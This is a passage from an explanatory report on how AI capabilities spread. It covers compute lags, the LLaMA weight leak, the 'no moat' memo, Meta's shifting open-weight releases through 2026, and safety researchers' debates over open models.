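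Faster progress of this kind could lengthen or shorten the leader's lead. If new methods triple efficiency on top of the usual improvement and the leader keeps them to itself, the ratio of effective compute rises from 10 to 30, and the lag at g = 9 becomes about 19 months. If everyone instead gets an extra threefold gain every year, g rises to 27 and the lag falls to about eight months.

Small developers may also benefit less from methods that everyone knows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the older LSTM design at different sizes. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. With a better balance between model size and data included, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10²³ operations. This is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped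 at about 10¹⁸. If gains do grow with scale, a single rate of algorithmic progress for all scales overstates how quickly an individual or a university can follow.

### When followers needn't pay for training

Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that developers can use only the models they train themselves. A company that releases its weights removes that limit. An individual with $100,000 no longer has to wait six years for Capability X if a developer with $1 billion releases a model that has it. The lag is then however long the developer waits before releasing the model. Someone who steals the weights can also use a model they didn't train. An API gives outsiders the capability too, but only on the developer's terms.

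Anyone who has a model's weights still has to pay to run it, and that cost is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models of a given ability by a factor of about three each year, excluding the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

### Ceilings and entrenched leaders

In the three-developer example, the leader keeps its advantage only while better performance remains possible and useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, the leaders had almost nothing left to gain, and cheaper training mainly helped everyone else catch up.

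*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that something similar will happen to language models even without a hard ceiling, because each further reduction in loss takes so much more compute. For example, under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, L ∝ C^(−0.05), where L is loss and C is compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always has a loss about 12% higher. The absolute gap between them therefore shrinks as the leader's loss falls.

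The convergence is slow, though. The gap halves only when the leader's loss halves, which takes about a million times as much compute, or more than six years at g = 9. A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal. It may give the leader's model a capability that no other model has, and in lawsuits or share trading a slightly better model can win most of the time. The rate at which OpenAI's loss has been falling in 2026 is also some evidence against an early plateau.

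*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument about diminishing returns to the compute a model uses while it answers. Adding more of this compute helps predictably for a while, then helps less. However, a company with ten times as many chips can also run ten times as many copies of the model on different tasks, and the returns to that don't necessarily diminish in the same way.

Leaders can also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient for users to switch to an equally good rival. Pilz and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all effect, and add that early profits can fund economies of scale or tactics that exclude smaller competitors. Such a company can use its revenue to keep R high in the lag formula, which would leave it well placed if a new method made large budgets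 useful again.

### Why a benchmark lag is only a rough guide to a compute lag

The four-month lag is based on test scores, while the formula uses effective compute. Converting one into the other assumes that models with equal scores have equal effective compute, which is often untrue.

Post-training is one reason. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores are probably from Epoch AI's capabilities index, in which case the 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's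 recent rate. A trailing developer that learned to do this kind of training could therefore catch up by a year or more without pre-training a larger model.

Followers can also train their models to do well on the tests. A distilled model may do nearly as well as its teacher on popular benchmarks but noticeably worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a much smaller one with 7 billion weights. The small model scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, where R1 scored 97%, but only 49% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72%.

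Release dates distort the comparison further. A leader that has finished a model but not released it is further ahead than the public scores suggest. But a follower that copies a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. If it learned of the method only when the leader's model came out and released its own four months later, it would have had about a month to work out the method. Followers that keep up this closely have probably started earlier.

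## What did GPT-3's spread and the LLaMA leak show?

If a developer keeps its model's weights private, anyone else who wants a similar model must pay to train one. OpenAI first tried this with GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI released only a version 8% of that size because it feared, among other things, that people would use the full model to write false news in bulk. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI released three larger versions by November, ending with the full model, and between releases it studied possible misuse with outside research institutions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) found little evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

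The delay also depended on other organizations' willingness to withhold large models. OpenAI's six-month review of the release mentions GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers did not release the large versions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also chose not to release the large GPT-2. But by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, so OpenAI was no longer withholding much. OpenAI finished the schedule anyway, to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

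### How GPT-3's abilities reached other developers

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so anyone who wanted a model like it had to build one. To find out how developers did this, Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted around 30 experts. Seven of the nine counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they had a similar design and purpose, performed as well or better, and took at least 10²³ operations to train.

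The seven-month lag for Gopher and the 23-month lag for OPT-175B come from this study. Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, but it only just counted as equal, since its accuracy averaged about 2% lower across 14 benchmarks. It was also only partly open, because researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights.

Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million in compute, a seventh of Cottier's $12 million estimate for GPT-3 (with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million). Including experiments and failed attempts, Meta spent about $6 million. Newer chips probably explain much of the saving, since Meta's Nvidia A100s can be up to six times as efficient as the older V100s that OpenAI used. Published methods and free software also made the job easier.

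Compute was the main obstacle for developers trying to match GPT-3, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Spending more on compute could partly make up for a lack of expertise. With about $2 million of compute, replicating GPT-3 would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, a developer could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with two years' experience between them might have been enough.

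Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thought they hadn't realised how useful one would be, or how predictably it would improve with scale, until GPT-3 succeeded. He guessed that without the published papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discoveries, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Keeping the weights secret therefore did little to slow OpenAI's strongest rivals, who didn't need them, but it was a much bigger obstacle for universities and small companies.

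Even those smaller groups got help from what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of things useful for building a model leads to the spread of the model itself. For example, Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a set of programs for training large language models, and Meta used some of its code for OPT-175B. Meta also trained OPT-175B on part of a large public collection of text that the volunteer group EleutherAI had assembled. OpenAI's paper listed GPT-3's training settings, which Cottier estimated would save someone replicating the model about 8% of the compute. A developer that wants to stop a cascade has to withhold its tools, data and settings as well as its weights, and it can't control what others publish.

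Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models in future, both for commercial reasons and to prevent misuse. OpenAI soon did so, keeping the details of GPT-4 secret. He also expected developers outside the top group to respond to this secrecy by releasing their own models. His case studies left out leaks and theft, which didn't seem to have played any part so far. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that the public could not freely download any model clearly better than GPT-3, but less than four months later they could.

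### LLaMA

In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta offered a new family of language models to academics, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. It would consider each application separately, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Meta argued that researchers couldn't work on problems such as bias and false statements without full access to large models.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the four models in *LLaMA* entirely on publicly available text. They trained smaller models for longer because small models cost less to run, even though the cheapest way to train a model to a given level of performance is usually to train a fairly large one for a short time.

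The table compares the four with GPT-3. A token is a word or a piece of one, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to medicine. The operation counts are approximate, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Training operations | A100 chip-hours | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | (older chips) | 43.9% |
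| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ | 82,000 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 135,000 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 530,000 | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,022,000 | 63.4% |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training operations. Cottier's cost estimate for OPT-175B implies roughly $2.10 per chip-hour. At that price, LLaMA-13B's final training run would have cost less than $300,000, or about a fortieth as much as GPT-3's.

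Developing the whole family cost much more. Meta used 2,048 A100s for about five months, which would have cost roughly $15 million at the same price, and the four final runs accounted for less than a third of the energy. So an organisation with a cluster of chips and a good training recipe could now match GPT-3 cheaply, but few organisations had both.

### The leak

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so a company has no central server to shut down. Another user proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the leaker was an unknown person to whom Meta had given access.

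Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, and both removed copies. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

The takedowns mostly affected people who obeyed the rules. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article on the leak, reports that Stanford researchers used LLaMA to make a chatbot called Alpaca but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Anyone less scrupulous could keep using the torrent. In *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, an article on the news site CyberScoop, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model was now in "the worst place of all", because it was still relatively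 closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

Most laptops at the time didn't have enough memory to run the leaked LLaMA-13B, which takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program he had written in an evening to run LLaMA on a MacBook. It used 4-bit quantization, which rounds each weight to fit in about half a byte. The rounding makes the model slightly less accurate, but it shrank LLaMA-13B to just under 8 gigabytes and LLaMA-7B to 4.

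The programmer Simon Willison had both working on his laptop by the next morning. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), he wrote that he had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware. On 12 March somebody got LLaMA-7B running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token. A day later it was running on a Pixel 6 phone. The largest LLaMA still needed expensive equipment, though one user fitted it onto a single A100 GPU.

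Willison also noted that companies such as OpenAI had previously had some control over how people used these models, and that this "thin layer of defence" was gone for anyone who ran one at home. He expected spam, romance scams and disinformation.

### Shared weights and secret weights

The leak was strong evidence against giving complete weights to many outsiders and trusting a licence to stop them from passing the files on, since one dishonest recipient was enough to spread them. There had already been a warning in August 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model online, although the company had intended to publish them anyway.

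Meta had distributed OPT-175B in much the same way ten months before LLaMA, apparently without a leak, perhaps because few people had much use for a stolen copy. OPT-175B was as large as GPT-3 and no better, and it needed several expensive chips to run.

The Center for AI Safety suggested hiding a different mark in each recipient's copy, as film studios do with the copies they send to critics. A mark might identify the leaker and so discourage others, but it can't retrieve a file that has already leaked.

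The LLaMA leak is much weaker evidence about weights that never leave the developer's own machines. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, so no approved researcher could have posted its weights on 4chan. A thief would have had to break in or find help inside the company. The leak therefore doesn't show that keeping weights secret is hopeless.

The leak changed very little about who could train a leading model. People who downloaded LLaMA got the model but not the 2,048 chips Meta had trained it on, and without them they couldn't build its successor. LLaMA was also behind the frontier. Touvron and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B some extra training to follow instructions, which raised its MMLU score to 68.9%, but the best OpenAI model in their comparison scored 77.4%. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. Of the four claims in the few-projects assumption, the leak bears almost entirely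 on the last, that what the few projects hold back stays held back.

### "We have no moat"

A Google engineer drew a much bolder conclusion in a memo he circulated inside the company in early April 2023. Luke Sernau, whom Fortune (2023) later identified as the author, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning lasting protection against competitors, and that volunteers working on open models were overtaking both companies while they watched each other. Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad published the memo in May in their newsletter SemiAnalysis, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), noting that they disagreed with it.

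Sernau's main evidence was how fast and cheap progress had been since the leak. A Pixel 6 phone that had needed 26 seconds for each token in mid-March now produced five tokens a second. Volunteers and universities had trained chatbots based on LLaMA, such as Vicuna, for a few hundred dollars or less. When researchers at Berkeley asked people to compare their chatbot Koala with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

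A method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made much of this possible. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in each of the model's large tables of weights. LoRA leaves a table W as it is, trains two much thinner tables, A and B, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

In LLaMA-13B, a square table W with 5,120 rows and columns contains about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain about 82,000 numbers, 320 times fewer to train. People can also share these small additions separately and combine several of them. Sernau expected such improvements to accumulate until small models overtook large ones, and thought that "giant models are slowing us down". He also thought few customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and advised Google to publish the weights of some small models.

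Sernau was right that cheap adaptation would last and that small models would become much more useful. In one of his *166 posts tagged "local-llms"* (2026), Willison describes an open model with 27 billion weights, running on his laptop, that could interpret the raw weights of another model. Researchers had demonstrated this with frontier models the day before. Sernau was also right that staff who move to competitors take secrets with them. Google took some of his advice in February 2024, when it released the weights of its small Gemma models but kept its best models closed.

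His prediction that open models would eclipse Google and OpenAI has not come true. The best open models were still about four months behind in early 2026, customers pay for closed models despite their restrictions, and the leading developers have kept training larger models from scratch. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *The Verge* in July 2023 that he believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, according to *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*.

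The error came partly from how Sernau counted costs. A $100 chatbot was cheap because Meta had already paid to train the LLaMA model underneath it, which took about 135,000 chip-hours for the 13-billion-weight version and about a million for the largest. Fine-tuning mostly taught these models to hold a conversation, and a short conversation is a poor test of how much a model knows or how well it reasons. Sernau's timeline includes one family of models that was not built on Meta's weights, but it came from Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips. Volunteers could keep improving LLaMA for very little money, but for a much stronger starting point they had to wait until somebody with a large cluster released one.

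### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to explain himself. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little protection it had. They also complained that the model had few safeguards. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

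The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead, and what it had done to trace the copies. They gave Meta until 15 June to reply.

Blumenthal and Hawley did, however, credit open models with helping outsiders find flaws and with keeping the field from being "dominated by a few select corporations". Their objection was that once criminals have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back.

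VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, it reported that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Meta released that version in July as Llama 2 and this time published the weights itself.

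## Why did Meta release its weights, and how did AI safety researchers respond?

When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, it gave up trying to choose who could have its weights. Almost anyone could download them for research or business. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta held back a fourth version, with 34 billion, because it hadn't had enough time to red team it (test it by trying to make it misbehave).

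The licence was free but had conditions. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta's permission, a rule that affected only a few of its largest rivals. Nobody was allowed to use the model's outputs to improve a different language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that these restrictions meant the licence was not open source.

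### Catching up with GPT-4

Llama 2 answered exam questions roughly as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but was much worse at programming. GPT-4 was far ahead of both. In July 2024, a year after Llama 2, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, named for its 405 billion weights. The table compares these models on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

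| Model | Released | Weights available | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Yes | 68.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 89.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Yes | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Judging by MMLU, a model as good as the original GPT-4 became available for download 16 months after GPT-4's release. By then, Llama 3.1 was only slightly behind the best closed models on these two tests. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on which Llama 3.1 scored 51.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4%.

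Meta reached the frontier mainly by spending more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 50 times as much as for the largest Llama 2. Meta's researchers changed the design very little and credited the improvement to better data and larger scale. Because one of the world's richest companies paid for this training run, Llama 3.1 is not evidence that small developers could reach the frontier. Meta released the model under a looser licence than before, which let people train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

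### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg explained the strategy in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Llama 3.1 came out. His example was Linux, the free operating system that gradually replaced the proprietary versions of Unix that large computer companies used to sell.

Much of the letter is about Meta's own interests. Meta's apps run on phones whose software Apple controls, and Zuckerberg resented the limits Apple had put on what Meta could build. He didn't want to depend on a competitor's model if AI became as important as phones. Releasing Llama would encourage other companies to write tools for it, adapt chips to it and find cheaper ways to run it, and Meta could use their work. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs.

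Zuckerberg thought Meta would lose little by releasing the weights. Meta made its money from advertising, so giving Llama away didn't lose it customers the way giving GPT-4 away would have for OpenAI. He also expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would give rivals only a small advantage.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued that more people could examine an open model and find its faults. He accepted that some people would misuse it, but thought that governments and large institutions, with far more compute, could use similar models to stop those people. He also argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because a model is easy to steal and most technology companies have weak security. He thought it would mainly deprive universities and small businesses of access.

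Zuckerberg was in effect denying two of the four claims in the few-projects assumption. He didn't think that a leader would stay usefully far ahead, or that whatever it withheld would remain unavailable to others. If he was right about both, keeping Llama closed would have made the world very little safer.

His argument about misuse is weaker. A bank with a thousand times as much compute as a fraudster can probably spot the fraudster's fake messages. But extra compute helps less against a terrorist who has made a pathogen, since the defenders have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the pathogen spreads. The claim that Meta had nothing to lose was true only as long as Meta didn't sell access to its models.

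### Safety researchers disagreed with one another

On 29 September 2023, protesters outside Meta's office in San Francisco accused the company of "irreversible proliferation". Holly Elmore, who went on to lead the campaign group PauseAI US, organised the protest. OpenAI and Google had more capable models, but the protesters chose Meta because the other two companies could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

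Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford, made a more qualified version of the argument that autumn. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), they accept that open-source software has done much good and that open release is reasonable for most AI models. But they argue that for some highly capable models that developers might build soon, the danger of misuse could outweigh the benefits, and developers cannot reverse a release.

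Seger and colleagues also explain why the comparison with Linux might fail. When somebody finds a security flaw in ordinary software, programmers can usually write a patch, and most users install it. There may be no clean way to remove a dangerous ability from a language model, because it isn't a mistake in a particular line of code. Users of open weights can also remove the developer's safeguards.

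The paper then considers whether developers could get each benefit of open release in another way. A company can pay outsiders for each flaw they report. It can give academics who need to study a model's insides deeper access than ordinary customers have, through a special API. It can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and watch for misuse between stages. To share power over AI more widely, it can give the public or outside bodies a say in how it runs its models.

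These substitutes vary in quality. A research API would avoid leaks like LLaMA's, but the company would still decide which researchers got access and could turn away its critics. A public say in a company's decisions is much weaker than having a copy of the model that the company can't take back.

Some AI safety researchers welcomed Meta's releases. Interpretability research, the study of what a network is doing internally, requires access to the numbers the network calculates on the way to its answer, which an ordinary API does not provide. Beren Millidge argued in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) that open models had allowed people outside the large companies to do much of the useful research on making AI do what its developers intend.

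It is less clear how far this supports releasing the most capable models, because small ones are enough for a lot of the work. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of 16 models built for research, with copies saved at 154 points during each model's training. The largest had 12 billion weights, far too few to compete with GPT-4. But researchers can't use Pythia to study abilities that only frontier models have, such as planning a long deception.

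### Howard's warning about concentrated power

Another worry was that restrictions on open models would leave a few companies in control. The best-known statement of this worry is *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai. Howard was responding to the licensing proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Howard argued that the developer of a language model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that it is safe, because the harm depends on what people do with it. Requiring such a guarantee would in practice prevent anyone outside the company from getting the full model. The public would have a filtered version, while employees of a few companies, and probably their governments, would have the full one. If AI is as powerful as the advocates of licensing believe, those insiders would gain enormous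 power over everyone else, and others would have strong reasons to steal the models or seize the companies. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and give society the same tools to defend itself.

Howard's argument depends on AI being very powerful, but AI that powerful is also dangerous if anyone can use it. His conclusion follows only if most people with the full model can protect themselves from the few who misuse it. That seems plausible for propaganda but much less plausible for engineered diseases. Howard and Seger disagree partly about how well people could defend themselves against such attacks, and partly about whether a small group of insiders is a more serious threat than a large number of outsiders.

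### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tried to make the dispute easier to settle with evidence. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), they argue the right measure is marginal risk, the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. A chatbot that explains how to culture bacteria adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well.

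They describe six steps for assessing this, which can be illustrated with fraudulent emails. The analyst first specifies the threat, such as criminals using an open model to write a personal message to each victim. The second step is to find out how much of this fraud already happens without open models, and the third is to examine existing defences, such as spam filters. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model makes the problem worse, asks how easily the defences could adapt, and finally states the assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

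Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most left out some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a model could produce dangerous text but not check whether the same text was available elsewhere. They concluded that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse, but they thought there was a much stronger case that open image generators had added to the harm from fake sexual images of real people.

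Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of releases because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive open models each make a certain kind of attack 10% more likely to succeed, none looks alarming compared with the one before, but together they raise the chance of success about 2.6-fold. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed at an earlier date. A harder problem is that good evidence about misuse often arrives only after the release.

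### The American government waits, and California tries to legislate

The US government adopted the language of marginal risk almost immediately. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered the Department of Commerce to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, evaluate it against agreed signs of danger, and be ready to act, which could include restricting access to a later model's weights. This policy works only if the government notices that a model is dangerous before its developer releases the weights.

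California's legislature went further the next month when it passed Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Llama 3.1 405B had used a little over a third of the compute threshold, so the bill would not have covered it, but another increase as large as the last one would have put Meta's next model well over the threshold.

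Open weights caused much of the controversy. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so Wiener amended the bill to require a shutdown only of copies the developer still controlled. The original developer would also have had some responsibility for versions that other people modified. Under a later amendment, this responsibility would have passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune the model. Most fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that, so Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over versions that thousands of strangers might make. Meta and many academics thought this would discourage open releases. The bill's supporters replied that a company unable to show reasonable care shouldn't release such a model.

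Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that the size threshold left out smaller and specialised models, which might be just as dangerous. The veto therefore did not settle how the law should treat open weights.

### Llama 4 and the retreat from openness

In 2024, Zuckerberg promised that Llama would stay open "generation after generation" (Entrepreneur, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*). He also expected the following year's models to be the best in the industry. Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but they were a disappointment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specially tuned, unreleased versions to get better benchmark scores. Meta never released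 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

That summer Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a statement, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that he still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but that superintelligence would bring new safety problems and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

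The new unit launched its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing the weights. At first, outsiders could use it only through Meta's own products, except for a few selected partners who had API access. Kahn points out that this made it less open than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta hoped to make later versions open.

Wang gave safety as the reason. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy didn't work*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from the same month, is consistent with this. It judged that without safeguards the model probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. Some of the safeguards that reduced the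 risk, such as watching for users who repeatedly try to misuse the model, work only if Meta runs the model itself.

The same report also contains a rough measurement of marginal risk. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in making such weapons. On biological threats, the best open model scored 56.3% and Muse Spark 50.0%. On chemical threats, Muse Spark led 66.7% to 53.3%. By the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, publishing Muse Spark might have added little to the biological danger. A critic of open release could instead conclude from the same figures that earlier releases had already raised the baseline to an uncomfortable level.

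Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed. Griffin and Wagner report in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* that Meta had begun to favour models it could charge people to use. This change removed one of Zuckerberg's main reasons for thinking that openness cost Meta nothing. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

### Meta opens some models again

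On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay making a familiar argument. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with few conditions, which Willison considered a clear improvement on the Llama licences (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Zuckerberg also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

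Meta kept that promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that uses 42 billion at a time and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training before release and found that it met the company's thresholds, but had not yet published the full evaluation report. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that the extra training had lowered the model's score on a widely used index of ability by only about one point. Because the open model is a later version of the Muse Spark that Meta had kept closed in April, it is unlikely to be much less capable, so its safety depends heavily on that training lasting once other people have the weights.

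The new licence is stricter than Llama's in some ways. Lambert says a company that earns more than $20 million a month and uses the model in its products needs a separate agreement with Meta. The conditions also cover the model's outputs and anything built from it. He expects many people to ignore the conditions.

Meta's best models remain closed. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in September. On 12 October, three days before the open release, it launched *Muse Wonder* (2026), which it calls its most capable series and offers through its API and its programming tool. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang has said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this approach with Zuckerberg's recent remark that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most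 powerful models secret.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after the closed version, when it had better models to sell. This resembles the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended, but with a very short first stage. The delay gives Meta some time to see how people misuse a model, but it leaves everyone else little time to prepare.

### Relying on one company's policy

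Within just over two years, Meta promised to keep every generation of its models open, closed its new models, and then opened its second-best one. No law required any of these changes. Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them, which is more oversight than Meta had before. But he holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so it is doubtful that the board could firmly resist him.

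People who had relied on Llama as a check on concentrated power got no major open language model from Meta for 16 months after Llama 4. Developers kept releasing open models, but most came from China, and whether to restrict those became a separate dispute in Washington. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one in October 2026 if Muse Spark Open and another new American model, Beam, had not been released. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg about the value of open AI. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), he said that if everyone uses AI that Meta designed, only Meta benefits, even if the models are fully open.

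People who had protested against Meta's releases had just as little reason to be reassured by the pause. Once several developers have models of similar ability, only one of them has to publish its weights for the public to have such a model. If each developer independently has a 20% chance of publishing, the chance of an open release is 20% with one developer, 49% with three and 89% with ten. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 as the "unilateralist's curse". If each member of a group can take some action alone, the group will tend to take it too often, because the member most optimistic about the results effectively decides for everyone.

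Real developers don't decide independently. Clear evidence that a model could help make a pathogen might persuade all of them to hold back, as Meta did with the first Muse Spark. But Zuckerberg's original reasons for openness, to avoid depending on rivals and get outsiders to improve the model, apply to any company that is behind and has little to lose by giving its model away. Meta published its best weights while it was trying to catch up, and stopped when it had a model it thought it could sell.

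## How does distillation copy abilities from one model to another?

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, doesn't require the stronger model's weights. Most large developers distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several leading Chinese developers of secretly distilling American models.

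### Learning from probabilities

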